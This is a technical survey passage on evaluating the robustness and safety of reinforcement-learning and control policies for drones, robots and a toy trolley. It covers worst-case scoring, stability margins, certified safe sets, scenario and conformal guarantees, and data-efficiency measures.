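A bad policy can do well on this measure. With a tolerated loss of 20 points, policy A has a limit of ±10%, while B has no limit because its score is 80 everywhere. A drone that never takes off also has no limit, because wind doesn't lower its score. Setting a minimum score avoids the problem. If the score must be at least 90, A still has a limit of ±10%, but B fails even under nominal conditions.

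Chen and colleagues ask the inverse question about errors in observations, where a single $\epsilon$ for every sensor makes little sense. In a preliminary test, they added a constant error to one observation at a time for a hopping robot with a normal reward of 3,548. Adding 0.4 to the torso's angle had no visible effect on the reward (3,584), but adding 0.4 to its angular velocity cut the reward to 415. An error in the robot's height did the most damage when the error was 0.3, while an error in the torso's angular velocity did the most at 0.4.

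Their method therefore gives each observation $i$ its own range $r_i(s)$, which also depends on the robot's state $s$. A robot about to fall can tolerate less error than a stable one. The ideal problem is to make the ranges as large as possible, summed over observations and averaged over the states the policy visits, while no attack within them costs more than $\beta$. This is too hard to solve exactly because an attack also changes which states the robot visits. Chen and colleagues approximate the effect of small errors and penalise attacks that change the policy's behaviour a lot, which leads to a simple formula:

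$$r_i(s) = \frac{\kappa - |g_i(s)|}{M_i(s)}.$$

Here $g_i$ measures how strongly the expected return responds to a small error in observation $i$, and $M_i$ bounds how quickly the effect grows as the error increases. The number $\kappa$ rises with the tolerated loss and is the same for all observations, so sensitive observations get narrower ranges.

The approximation is useful but does not provide a guarantee. Chen and colleagues tested all 48 combinations of three robots, four learning algorithms and four tolerances, and recorded the largest loss from the same four attacks in each. That loss stayed within the tolerance in 37 cases (77%). Some failures were large, such as a hopper policy that lost 127.7 with a tolerance of 40. A stronger attack might have turned some of the 37 successes into failures.

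The tolerance applies to discounted return, which a fall late in the episode barely affects. The WocaR-PPO hopper policy passed at a tolerance of 40 because it never lost more than 21.7 points of discounted return, but the trained attacker halved its total reward per episode, from 3,358 to 1,663. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest using average return.

### Constraint violations under perturbation

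Reward and safety can respond very differently to the same change. For example, suppose a drone should hover at 2.5 metres and must stay above 2 metres. Its controller supplies the thrust needed for the assumed mass, plus 10 newtons for every metre that the drone is too low. An extra payload of $\Delta m$ kilograms then makes the drone settle $9.81\,\Delta m / 10$ metres below its target. It hovers at 2.01 metres with an extra 0.5 kg and at 1.91 metres with 0.6 kg. The tracking error grows smoothly from 0.49 to 0.59 metres, so a plot of it would not show that the share of time below the limit, measured after the drone settles, jumps from 0% to 100%.

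*Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (2020) treats this as a problem of its own, in which an agent must satisfy constraints in an environment that differs from the one it trained in. To its authors' knowledge, nobody had yet studied how such a difference affects constraints at test time. Wang, Miao and Zou (2022), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, state the goal in general form:

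$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\omega \in \mathbb{D}} J(\pi,\omega) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi,\omega) \le d \ \text{ for every } \omega \in \mathbb{D},$$

where $J$ is the expected reward and $J_C$ the expected cost. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (2024) adapts CPO to the same goal, with theoretical guarantees on reward and constraint violation at each training step. The constraint is strict across models but not across episodes, because $J_C$ is still an average.

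The model that gives the lowest reward may differ from the one that is worst for a constraint. For example, a heavy payload pulls a drone towards its lower height limit, while a drone that is lighter than expected may overshoot its upper limit. Testers therefore have to search for the worst-case model separately for each constraint.

Some training methods now apply pessimism directly to the cost. The library *RobustRLlib* (2026) includes SPiDR, which trains a constrained policy on randomised models and adds a penalty to the cost wherever those models predict different next states. The policy then avoids situations in which its safety depends on which model is right.

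Kim and Sreenath report crashes separately from tracking error in their drone experiment. The drone has to move a load on a flexible cable along a looping path. Training covered loads up to 0.25 kg and cables up to 0.5 metres. The harder test used a 0.5 kg load, a 1 metre cable, and random forces and torques with twice the range. One of the methods, EPOpt, trains on the share of sampled models where it performs worst.

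| Method | Error, training conditions | Error, harder test | Crashes, harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7.5 cm | 18.2 cm | 40% |
| PPO with domain randomisation | 7.8 cm | 14.6 cm | 12% |
| EPOpt | 9.1 cm | 13.9 cm | 16% |
| RARL | 8.4 cm | 15.2 cm | 25% |
| RAPO | 7.6 cm | 9.4 cm | 0% |

Plain PPO tracks best under training conditions but crashes most often in the harder test, so nominal performance would have been a poor guide to safety. The errors reported for the harder test exclude episodes with a crash, which makes the methods that crash look better than they are. PPO's error of 18.2 centimetres, for example, covers only the 60% of flights in which it did not crash.

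The number of flights is uncertain. Kim and Sreenath say the crash rates come from 20 episodes, but 12% and 16% of 20 are not whole numbers. Twenty episodes for each of five seeds, or 100 flights in total, would fit these rates. RAPO had no crashes, which puts the 95% upper bound on its crash rate at 3% if there were 100 independent flights, but 14% if there were 20. Even with 100 flights, the gap between 12% and 16% could easily be due to chance.

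Dulac-Arnold and colleagues built a test suite that can impose constraints and perturb actions, observations and physical parameters. For one experiment, *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020) reports the task reward and the average number of violations of each constraint as the weight on the constraints changes. Plotting the same figures against the size of a perturbation would show which constraint fails first and how far the reward has fallen by then.

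### Whether to score by the worst case

The main argument for worst-case scoring is that the probability of each condition may be unknown. A drone manufacturer can measure how its product flies with 0.6 kg but may not know how many customers will attach that much. An average over payloads is also of little use to a customer who always carries 0.6 kg. The argument is stronger if somebody is trying to cause a failure, because an attacker will pick the worst condition however rare it would otherwise be.

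The main argument against worst-case scoring is that the score depends entirely on the edge of the uncertainty set, which the tester may have chosen carelessly. In RRLS, the ant's front left leg has a nominal mass of 0.04, but the set extends to 3.0, 75 times as much, and so includes robots nobody would build. Domain randomisation's worst score on the ant in this set is 20 points, against an average of 7,501.

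Preparing for such conditions can lower average performance. M2TD3 has a far better worst score on the ant (2,323) but a lower average (5,577). If the robot encounters its worst model with probability $p$ and otherwise a random model from the grid, M2TD3 has the higher expected score only when $p$ is above about 46%. RARL has a better worst score than TD3 on all five robots but a lower average on three of them. On the cheetah, RARL loses most of the average score, and its worst score is still negative, so it remains unusable in the worst conditions.

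Theoretical results for simple systems are consistent with this. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) proves that, with a suitable choice of models, domain randomisation approaches the best controller at the optimal rate as data accumulate. The paper proves a looser bound for worst-case control and conjectures that the gap is an unavoidable result of caution.

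RAPO offers a compromise between the average and the worst case. It weights each sampled model in proportion to $\rho(\omega)\,e^{-\beta' q(\pi,\omega)}$, so models in which the policy does badly count for more. At $\beta' = 0$ this is the ordinary average, and as $\beta'$ grows it approaches the worst case. Used as a score for policy A over ±12%, it gives 83 at $\beta' = 0$, 65 at 0.01 and almost 0 at 0.1. The tester has to justify $\beta'$ instead of the edge of the range, which is not obviously easier, but including an unlikely model in the set no longer determines the score by itself.

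A better compromise is often to treat reward and constraints differently. The 2020 paper on model misspecification includes an objective that takes the worst case for the constraint but not for the return. This suits a delivery drone, which may fly slowly with an unusual payload but must not hit anybody. The set of perturbations still needs a justifiable limit, which the manufacturer can sometimes impose. If the drone weighs its payload before take-off and refuses anything above 0.5 kg, it is reasonable to require safety at every weight up to 0.5 kg.

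## Margins and guarantees

A drone that never exceeds its 2-metre height limit in test flights has a violation rate of zero, whether its closest approach to the limit was a centimetre or a metre. These cases differ in their margin, the distance between a trajectory (the states recorded in a single run) and the constraint. Engineers also use "margin" for the distance between the nominal model and the nearest model with which the controller would fail. A controller whose trajectories stay far from the constraint may still fail with a slightly different model.

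### Distance to the constraint in one run

For a constraint $c(x,u) \le 0$, the minimum constraint distance of a run is

$$d_{\min} = \min_k \big(-c(x_k, u_k)\big).$$

For the drone, $c = 2 - z$, so $d_{\min}$ is the lowest height of the flight minus 2 metres. If $d_{\min}$ is negative, the drone broke the limit, and $|d_{\min}|$ is the furthest it flew below 2 metres.

This distance gives late warning when a system has momentum. A barrier function $h(x)$, which is at least zero in the states that count as safe, can account for speed. For a simulated drone, Kushwaha and Biron use $h = \alpha(z - z_{\min}) + \beta \dot z$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, a drone at 2.1 metres falling at 1 metre per second has $h = 0.1 - 0.5 = -0.4$, although it is still 10 centimetres above the limit. The minimum barrier value over a run therefore exposes near misses that height alone does not. Its value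 depends on $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so results from different barrier functions aren't comparable.

Signal temporal logic (STL) extends the idea to requirements with several parts, such as "always stay above 2 metres and eventually reach the landing pad". The robustness degree of a run, as *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Average Space Robustness* (2016) defines it, is how far the recorded signal can change before the verdict on the requirement changes. Computing it exactly is often hard, so engineers build a substitute from simple rules. In *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), the statement $x \le c$ scores $c - x$, "and" takes the smaller of two scores, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" works like a long chain of "and", so it takes the minimum over time:

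$$\rho(\text{always } x \le c) = \min_k\,(c - x_k).$$

If the limit is 0.25 and the recorded values are 0, 0.10, 0.18, 0.21 and 0.12, the differences are 0.25, 0.15, 0.07, 0.04 and 0.13, and the run scores 0.04, the smallest of these. The "eventually" operator takes the maximum over time instead.

*STL Robustness Risk over Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes* (2021) gives an example with six trajectories. One crosses a forbidden region and scores −0.15, one barely avoids it and scores 0.01, and the other four score 0.25. A yes-or-no check would put the near miss in the same class as the four that score 0.25.

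The substitute score can understate the true robustness degree. The requirement "$x \le 5$ or $x \ge 5$" holds for every $x$, so no change to the signal can violate it, but the rules give a score of $|x - 5|$, which is zero at $x = 5$. Mixed units cause more trouble in practice. If one part of a requirement is in metres and another in degrees, the minimum depends on how the engineer scaled them. The minimum also depends only on the worst moment, so a run that touches the limit once scores the same as one that stays at it for an hour.

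Some requirements are about timing. *Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications* (2021) uses a score for how far events can shift in time without changing whether the requirement is met. A drone that must land within 60 seconds and lands after 58 has a margin of 2 seconds, regardless of how accurately it lands.

STL robustness describes a single run under the wind and payload of that run, whereas robustness in the previous section referred to performance over a set of models.

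### A controller with one number

Consider a trolley that has to stay near a mark on the floor. Its distance from the mark is $x$, and at each step

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + b\,u_k + w_k, \qquad |w_k| \le 0.1.$$

Here $w_k$ is a push from outside, and $b$ is the strength of the motor, nominally 1. The trolley starts at 0 and must keep $|x| \le 0.25$. The controller is $u_k = -Kx_k$, so the engineer chooses only $K$.

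Substituting the controller gives $x_{k+1} = (1 - bK)\,x_k + w_k$. Each push survives into the next step multiplied by $1 - bK$, into the one after by $(1 - bK)^2$, and so on. In the worst case all the contributions have the same sign, and the deviation approaches

$$0.1\,\big(1 + |1-bK| + |1-bK|^2 + \dots\big) = \frac{0.1}{1 - |1 - bK|}.$$

This is at most 0.25 when $|1 - bK| \le 0.6$, or $0.4 \le bK \le 1.6$. The trolley is therefore safe for any $b$ from 0.4 to 1.6 with $K = 1$, and from 0.8 to 3.2 with $K = 0.5$. At the nominal $b = 1$, $K = 1$ keeps the trolley closer to the mark, with a worst deviation of 0.1 compared with 0.2 for $K = 0.5$. But neither controller is safe over the other's whole range. $K = 1$ fails if the motor is twice as strong as expected, and $K = 0.5$ fails if it is 30% too weak.

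Suppose $K = 1$ and the motor has $b = 1.9$, well outside the safe range. If every push is 0.1 in the same direction, the trolley never gets further than 0.1 from the mark, and the run has a margin of 0.15, the same as with the nominal motor. If the pushes alternate in direction, the trolley goes to 0.1, −0.19 and then 0.27, and breaks the limit at the third step. This failure could not be predicted from the trajectory margin of the first run.

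### Gain margin, phase margin and the H-infinity norm

Control engineers usually measure the distance to a bad model by asking when the system becomes unstable. Seiler, Packard and Gahinet (2020), in *An Introduction to Disk Margins*, define the two classical margins with a multiplier $f$ on the loop. Let $L(j\omega)$ be the loop's frequency response, a complex number that gives the change in size and timing of a sine wave of frequency $\omega$ after one trip through the controller and the machine. The real machine has response $fL$, with $f = 1$ if the model is right. Starting from a stable loop, the system reaches the edge of instability when, at some frequency,

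$$1 + f L(j\omega) = 0,$$

because the feedback then sustains the wave by itself.

The gain margin is the range of positive numbers $f = g$ around 1 for which the loop stays stable. It covers errors in strength, such as a motor that responds 30% too strongly. The phase margin covers errors in timing. It is the largest angle $\phi$ for which the loop stays stable with $f = e^{-j\phi'}$ at every $|\phi'| < \phi$. Dividing this angle, in radians, by the frequency at which the loop would fail converts it into a delay. In an example from Seiler and colleagues, the gain can rise by a factor of 3.6 and the phase margin is 29.1° at 1.78 radians per second, so the loop can tolerate a delay of about 0.29 seconds.

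The H-infinity norm of a stable system $G$ is its greatest amplification of any sine wave:

$$\|G\|_\infty = \sup_\omega \bar\sigma\big(G(j\omega)\big),$$

where $\bar\sigma$ is the largest singular value, which for one input and one output is simply $|G(j\omega)|$. It yields a margin through the small-gain theorem. Suppose the true motor response is $(1 + \Delta)$ times the nominal one, where $\Delta$ is any stable error, possibly different at each frequency. If $T$ is the nominal response from the output of $\Delta$ back round the loop to its input, the system stays stable whenever $\|\Delta\|_\infty < 1/\|T\|_\infty$.

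For the trolley, the measures do not agree on which controller is more robust.

| Measure, at nominal $b = 1$ | $K = 1$ | $K = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Worst deviation | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Range of $b$ that satisfies the constraint | 0.4 to 1.6 | 0.8 to 3.2 |
| Range of $b$ that is stable (gain margin) | 0 to 2 | 0 to 4 |
| Phase margin | 60° | 75.5° |
| Delay that makes the loop unstable | 1 step | 2.6 steps |
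| Relative error allowed by $\|T\|_\infty$ | 100% | 100% |

The controller with $K = 0.5$ has better gain and phase margins. The two controllers score equally on the H-infinity test, because it treats increases and decreases in $b$ alike and both controllers stop working at $b = 0$. If $b$ may be wrong by up to 50% either way, then of the two, only the one with $K = 1$ always meets the constraint.

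The loop can also stay stable with much more error than the constraint allows. With $K = 1$ and $b = 1.9$ it is stable, but the worst deviation is 1.0, four times the limit. If the measurement arrives one step late, $K = 1$ makes the trolley swing for ever (from 1 it goes to 1, 0, −1, −1, 0 and back to 1). With $K = 0.5$ and the same delay, the loop remains stable, but the worst deviation rises to 0.33, which also breaks the constraint.

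The H-infinity norm from the pushes to the position is also unsuitable for checking a limit on position, because it bounds a signal's average power, not its peak. With the late measurement and $K = 0.5$, the norm is 2.83. Multiplying it by 0.1 gives an estimated deviation of 0.28, which is below the true worst case of 0.33.

Good gain and phase margins don't rule out a nearby failure, because each allows only one kind of error at a time. Seiler and colleagues construct a loop with a respectable phase margin of 45° and gain range of 0.2 to 2.1, in which small simultaneous errors in gain and phase cause instability. They note that hand-designed controllers were typically too simple to have this problem. An optimiser searching over a rich class of controllers can easily create it by improving both classical margins while reducing the loop's tolerance to combined errors. Their remedy is the disk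 margin, the size of the largest disk of complex multipliers $f$ around 1 that the loop tolerates.

Machines with several motors or sensors raise the same problem. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) computes margins for an aircraft one loop at a time, which is common practice. Seiler and colleagues warn that this can be too optimistic because errors can occur in several loops at once.

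### Optimal controllers with no guaranteed margin

Some design methods guarantee stability margins, so the engineer doesn't need to check them for each design. In continuous time and with exact knowledge of the full state, LQR always tolerates any gain factor from one half upwards and any phase error below 60°, as *Guaranteed Stability Margins for Decentralized Linear Quadratic Regulators* (2023) sets out. In the wing-rock study, backstepping, another design method, had margins as large as LQR's in the case tested, but only LQR's were guaranteed at every flight condition.

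Most machines do not measure their full state. The standard extension, linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) control, adds a Kalman filter, which estimates the missing quantities by combining noisy measurements with the model's predictions. The resulting controller is optimal for the assumed model and noise, but Doyle (1978) showed in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* that it has no guaranteed margins.

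His proof is a counterexample with two states, one input and one measurement. Let $q$ be the weight on errors in the task objective and $\sigma$ the strength of the assumed disturbance. With $f = 2 + \sqrt{4+q}$ and $d = 2 + \sqrt{4+\sigma}$, the optimal loop can be stable only if the true gain, relative to the model, satisfies

$$1 - \frac{d + f - 4}{2df} \;<\; g \;<\; 1 + \frac{1}{df}.$$

As $q$ and $\sigma$ grow, both limits approach 1. At $q = \sigma = 1$ the upper limit is 1.056, and at $q = \sigma = 1000$ it is 1.0009, so an actuator that is a tenth of a percent too strong makes the system unstable. The filter causes this fragility because it predicts the effect of each action from the nominal gain. Doyle noted the irony that engineers had often raised $q$ and $\sigma$ believing this made a design less sensitive.

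The machine itself is not especially hard to control. In calculations from the note *doyle counterexample*, a simple PID controller has a phase margin of 46.1°, compared with 9.0° for the LQG controller with $q = \sigma = 1$. However, a larger phase margin does not guarantee more tolerance of delay. The PID controller tolerates a delay of only 0.077 seconds, compared with 0.132 seconds for LQG, because it reacts much faster.

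Reinforcement learning has the same problem, since LQG is a special case of learning from incomplete observations. In *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Venkataraman and Seiler (2018) converted Doyle's example to 0.1-second time steps and searched for a policy by gradient ascent on the reward from 30,000 random starting points. To save time, they calculated the reward exactly instead of estimating it from simulations.

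| Controller | Stable gain range | Phase margin |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal LQG | 0.9802 to 1.0007 | 0.070° |
| Policy found by search | 0.9633 to 1.0109 | 0.331° |

The policy's task objective was about 8% worse than the optimum, and the policy was almost as fragile as the optimal controller. Training with stronger random disturbances would not have helped, because in this example more disturbance makes the margins smaller. Simulating gain errors during training, by multiplying the policy's actions by a random factor, did help. Larger errors increased the disk margin but also worsened performance.

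Their second example, a simplified flexible aircraft, shows a more serious problem with judging policies by reward. Over 25 training runs, the final objective ranged only from 0.0075 to 0.0085, but the guaranteed tolerance to an increase in gain varied from 1.3% to 31%. Ranking those policies by reward would give almost no information about which would still work on a slightly different aircraft.

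*Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (2026) reports the same difficulty on real instruments. Every LQG controller that beat the existing hand-tuned one on both performance measures had a poor phase margin. Adding an H-infinity bound to the design improved the margins. Safety constraints can also remove a margin that a method normally has. *Safe Stabilizing Linear Feedback* (2026) derives the optimal linear controller that satisfies a set of barrier constraints and finds that LQR's usual margins no longer apply. It also gives a separate design that restores certified margins.

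A small margin can be due to the machine, its sensors or its actuators rather than a poor controller. The textbook chapter *Frequency Domain Design* considers balancing a pole on a cart by measuring only the cart's position. Any linear controller that balances the pole amplifies some disturbance by a factor of at least 8, so changing the loop's response by about 14% at one frequency, in the worst direction, is enough to make the system unstable. Measuring a point far enough up the pole removes the main obstacle to a larger margin. The chapter also works through the X-29, an experimental aircraft that was unstable by design. Given its actuators and required speed of response, the best achievable phase margin was about 35°, below the usual aerospace requirement of 45°. Comparing margins is therefore fair only between controllers for the same machine with the same sensors and actuators.

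### Certified sets

A gain margin describes which models are tolerable. A certified set describes which states are. To certify a safe set, an engineer proves that once the state is inside, it can never leave, for any model and disturbance in the uncertainty set, and that every state inside satisfies the constraint. For the trolley with $K = 1$ and $b$ between 0.4 and 1.6, the proof takes one line. If $|x_k| \le 0.25$, then

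$$|x_{k+1}| \le 0.6 \times 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.25.$$

The whole permitted interval is therefore a certified safe set.

A region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system eventually settles at its target. These states need not belong to a safe set. For example, a drone may start at 2.1 metres, dip to 1.9 and then settle at 2.5. A drone can also be safe without settling anywhere, for example by circling for ever at 3 metres.

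The volume of a certified set depends on the proof as well as on the controller. Researchers often compare certified sets by volume, reasonably assuming that a controller proven safe from more states is more useful. Suppose full thrust slows a falling drone by 5 metres per second every second. At a height $s$ above the limit and a falling speed $v$, it can stop in time if $v^2 \le 10s$. An engineer without good data on the motors may only be able to prove half that braking power, which certifies $v^2 \le 5s$. Up to any given height, the certified set then covers 71% of the falling states that are actually safe. Better motor data would enlarge the certified set without any change to the controller.

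Simulation helps to show whether a certified set is small because the proof is conservative or because the controller is weak. If runs that start just outside the set soon violate the constraint, the controller is at its limit there. If thousands of these runs stay safe, the proof is probably too conservative, although the runs do not certify the extra states. The true safe set contains the certified set and excludes the starting states of failed runs, so the gap between the certified set and those states is more informative than the certified volume alone.

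Volume also exaggerates differences when there are many state variables. A drone moving freely in space has twelve (position, orientation and their rates of change). Shrinking a set by 10% along each of them leaves $0.9^{12}$, or 28%, of its volume. Some of the volume may also consist of states the machine never visits. The share of realistic starting states that fall inside the set is easier to interpret.

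### Whether a guarantee is better than trials

A proof covers every case in the uncertainty set, including disturbances that random testing would almost never produce. Suppose the trolley has $K = 1$ and $b = 1.6$, and the pushes can reach 0.12 instead of 0.1. Its worst deviation is then 0.30, which is over the limit. But starting from the mark, the trolley crosses the limit only after at least four strong pushes in a row, alternating in direction, so a long series of random trials could easily miss a violation that is immediately clear from the formula.

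The formula does so only if the engineer uses 0.12 as the bound on the pushes. An engineer who believes that pushes never exceed 0.1 will obtain a valid proof that the trolley stays within 0.25, but the trolley will eventually go beyond that limit. Brunke and colleagues point out more generally that safety guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure in the formal problem statement. If the true system lies outside the assumed set, the proof remains valid for the systems in that set but does not cover the true one.

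Trials test the real trolley, with its actual $b$, delay and pushes, whether or not anybody wrote them down. A trolley judged safe by a proof for $b$ up to 1.6 will break its limit within a short test if $b$ is actually 1.9 and the pushes vary at random. A guarantee therefore beats trials only if the set it assumes covers the real trolley and pushes. To justify that set, somebody has to measure $b$ on enough trolleys and record enough pushes, and that evidence has the same limits as any zero-failure test. A guarantee still reduces the amount of evidence needed, since measuring a motor's strength takes far fewer runs than waiting for four unlucky pushes.

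### Guarantees with a probability attached

Sometimes nobody can name a defensible uncertainty set but data are available. The scenario method draws $N$ systems at random, designs a controller that satisfies the constraint for all of them, and bounds the share of other systems for which it fails. For convex problems in which the engineer chooses $n$ numbers, the standard bound is

$$\Pr(\text{failure share} > \epsilon) \;\le\; \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \binom{N}{i}\,\epsilon^i\,(1-\epsilon)^{N-i}.$$

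For the trolley, the engineer could measure $b$ on $N$ trolleys and choose the $K$ that makes the largest $|1 - bK|$ as small as possible. This problem has two unknowns, $K$ and that largest value. With 473 trolleys and a largest value of at most 0.6, the engineer can be 95% confident that the chosen $K$ is safe for at least 99% of trolleys. If $K$ had been fixed beforehand, 299 trolleys would have been enough. The extra 174 are needed because the engineer uses the same data to choose the controller and to support the guarantee. The number of trolleys needed rises with the number of unknowns, reaching about 1,570 for ten.

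The bound holds for any distribution of $b$, provided the measured trolleys are drawn independently from the same population as the ones in use. A guarantee based on measurements of new motors therefore does not extend to worn ones, and one based on simulator samples applies only to the simulator.

Conformal prediction gives a similar guarantee for prediction errors. An engineer sets aside $N$ recorded transitions not used to train the model, calculates the model's error on each, and sorts the errors. The margin $\rho$ is the $k$-th smallest error, with $k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. If the next error is exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, it will be at most $\rho$ with probability at least $1 - \alpha$. With 2,000 transitions and $\alpha = 0.05$, the margin is the 1,901st smallest error.

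Kushwaha and Biron's safety filter uses such a margin, though their experiments use the 95th percentile of the errors instead. They prove that a system that starts safe stays safe if the error never exceeds $\rho$ and the filter never needs slack. In the conformal version, this holds with probability $1 - \alpha$, but only for one step and one constraint. They also compared the theory with measured violations.

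Extending the guarantee to a whole episode requires much more data. With 1,000 steps and two constraints, there are 2,000 chances for an error to exceed the margin. By the simplest argument, being 98% sure that none does requires $\alpha = 0.02/2000$, or one in 100,000, for each. With only 2,000 recorded errors, the formula sets the margin at the 2,001st smallest, which does not exist, so the margin is infinite and no action can satisfy the filter. A finite margin would require about 100,000 recorded transitions.

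Exchangeability also fails because the recorded transitions came from random actions, while the trained policy visits other states, where the model may be less accurate. Kushwaha and Biron acknowledge this and recommend checking the errors against $\rho$ during operation. If clearly more than 5% of the errors exceed a 95% margin, the guarantee no longer applies.

Their measurements cover six tasks with three seeds each, with and without the filter.

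| Task | Margin $\rho$ | Violation rate, SAC alone | Violation rate, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole, balancing | 0.0009 | 23.0% | 0% |
| Cart and pole, following a path | 0.0009 | 35.0% | 0% |
| Drone, hovering | 0.0013 | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Drone, following a path | 0.0013 | 12.5% | 0.4% |
| Walker with a speed limit | 0.698 | 77.8% | 37.0% |
| Cheetah with a speed limit | 1.782 | 97.9% | 82.8% |

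Kushwaha and Biron conclude that $\rho$, which an engineer can calculate before training, predicts whether the filter will work. The pattern is plausible, although six tasks on four machines are too few to establish it firmly. Because the filter often used slack on the walker and the cheetah, the theorem's conditions did not hold there. The formula implies that the safety condition becomes hard to meet once the robot is over the speed limit, although the paper says it becomes trivial and gives this as part of its explanation. In the walker's worst states, with a barrier value of −7.8, the filter requires a predicted next value of at least $0.1 \times (-7.8) + 0.698 \approx -0.08$. The walker would have to lose almost all its excess speed in a single step, which is presumably why the filter used slack.

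The violation rates are doubtful. For the unfiltered methods on the two running robots, the rate equals the average cost divided by 1,000, as it should if each unsafe step adds 1 to the cost and an episode has 1,000 steps. With the filter, the cheetah's average cost of 191 would imply a rate of 19%, but the reported rate is 82.8%. The walker's average cost of 66 would imply 7%, but the reported rate is 37%. Either the filtered episodes were much shorter or the filtered and unfiltered rates measure different things.

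The 0% violation rates for the cart are even less reliable. The cart must stay within 0.2 metres of the centre, so the smaller of its two barrier values can never exceed 0.2, but the reported minimum while balancing is about 1.94, which would fit a limit of roughly 2 metres. The average cost while balancing is also 9.6 both with and without the filter, although SAC alone supposedly broke the limit in 23% of steps. If the filter's violation rate refers to a looser limit, the 0% does not show that the cart stayed within 0.2 metres. Testing a guarantee requires a monitor that is independent of the filter and applies the original constraint to every method in the same way.

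## How much data a controller needs

A method is data-efficient if it needs little interaction with the system to reach a stated level of performance or safety. Any measure of data efficiency therefore depends on the level chosen and on what counts as interaction. On a physical machine, collecting data takes time. A conformal margin needs 100,000 recorded transitions to cover a whole episode, which is about half an hour of operation at 50 steps per second. A single CRAX run uses 5,000 times as many steps.

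### Targets, budgets and areas

Let $\hat R(t)$ be a policy's average reward per test episode after it has learned from an amount $t$ of data. Plotting $\hat R$ against $t$ gives the learning curve. An experimenter can read from it how much data the method needs to reach a target, or how well the policy performs at a fixed budget $T$:

$$t_{\text{target}} = \min\{t : \hat R(t) \ge R_{\text{target}}\}, \qquad \text{performance at budget} = \hat R(T).$$

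The area under the curve takes the whole of training into account. Tomilin and colleagues define reward efficiency as

$$\text{RewEff} = \frac{\bar R}{\hat R^\star}, \qquad \bar R = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \hat R(t)\,dt.$$

Here $\bar R$ is the average height of the learning curve over a training run of length $T$, and $\hat R^\star$ is the highest final reward on the task among the compared methods, excluding plain PPO. Including PPO's high rewards would push the scores of the constrained methods towards zero.

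Suppose learner A's score on a drone task rises steadily to 80 over the first 100 minutes of flight and then stays there. Learner B's score rises steadily to 100 over 400 minutes and then stays there. B's score passes A's at 320 minutes.

| Measure | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data to reach a score of 60 | 75 min | 240 min | A |
| Data to reach a score of 90 | never | 360 min | B |
| Score after 200 minutes | 80 | 50 | A |
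| Score after 400 minutes | 80 | 100 | B |
| Reward efficiency over 400 minutes | 0.70 | 0.50 | A |
| Reward efficiency over 800 minutes | 0.75 | 0.75 | equal |
| Reward efficiency over 1,200 minutes | 0.77 | 0.83 | B |

Any measure of data efficiency can rank two learners in either order, depending on choices such as the target score. If an application requires a score of 90, a learner that never reaches 90 is useless however fast it learns. The experimenter should therefore take the target from the application and fix it before seeing the learning curves. When an experiment uses several random seeds, some runs may never reach the target. Averaging only the successful runs makes an unreliable method look fast, so the experimenter should report the share of runs that reached the target alongside the median amount of data needed to reach it.

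Learning theorists use a stricter version of the target. The sample complexity of an algorithm is the number of samples $N(\epsilon, \delta)$ that guarantees a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best one, with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\Pr\big(J^{\pi^*} - J^{\pi_N} \le \epsilon\big) \ge 1 - \delta,$$

where $J^\pi$ is the expected discounted reward. For a problem with $S$ states, $A$ actions and a simulator that can start from any state, the best possible guarantee grows as $SA/((1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2)$, apart from constants and logarithms. Halving the tolerated gap quadruples the data, and raising the discount factor $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by 1,000. These figures describe the hardest problem of a given size. They do not predict how many minutes a particular drone needs, and a drone's continuous height and speed make $S$ infinite anyway.

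### Reward efficiency in CRAX

On the easiest level of the eight CRAX tasks, P3O has the highest mean reward efficiency of four constrained methods, at 0.59, compared with 0.51 for PPOLag and 0.48 for PPOPID. Tomilin and colleagues point out that ranking the methods by final reward gives a different order. P3O learned faster than both Lagrangian methods on five tasks, but at the end of training P3O and PPOLag each had the highest safe reward on two. PPOLag also finished within the cost budget on seven tasks, compared with five for P3O.

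The mean hides large differences between tasks. FOCOPS is the most efficient method on robot-arm reaching and two of the navigation tasks, but it barely learns on three of the locomotion tasks.

Reward efficiency is a relative score, because $\hat R^\star$ depends on which methods are in the comparison. Suppose methods A and B score 0.70 and 0.50 on one task, and 0.40 and 0.55 on another. A has the higher average, 0.55 against 0.525. If the experimenter adds a learner C that finishes the first task with twice B's reward, A's and B's scores on that task fall to 0.35 and 0.25. B now has the higher average, 0.40 against 0.375, although neither A nor B has changed. Publishing the raw curves lets readers recalculate the scores.

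Tomilin and colleagues write that the formula gives the best method on each task a value near 1. This is true only if that method gets close to its final reward early. Learner B has the best final score after 400 minutes, but its reward efficiency is 0.50.

The area also depends on where the reward's zero point is set. On the Height task, the humanoid earns 1 point per step whether or not it moves forward, so a policy that has learned nothing about walking can still have some area under its curve. In the drone example, adding 100 points to every score would raise A to 0.85 and B to 0.75 over 400 minutes.

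### What counts as data

Most papers measure data in steps, but the length of a step varies. *EfficientTDMPC* (2026) applies each action for two simulator steps in its tests, so 200,000 steps involve 100,000 decisions. In CRAX, a step lasts 0.008 seconds for the rolling sphere and 0.05 seconds for the six-legged robot. The same 500 million steps are therefore 46 days of movement for the sphere and 289 days for the robot. Seconds of operation are easier to compare, and they show how long a physical experiment would have to run.

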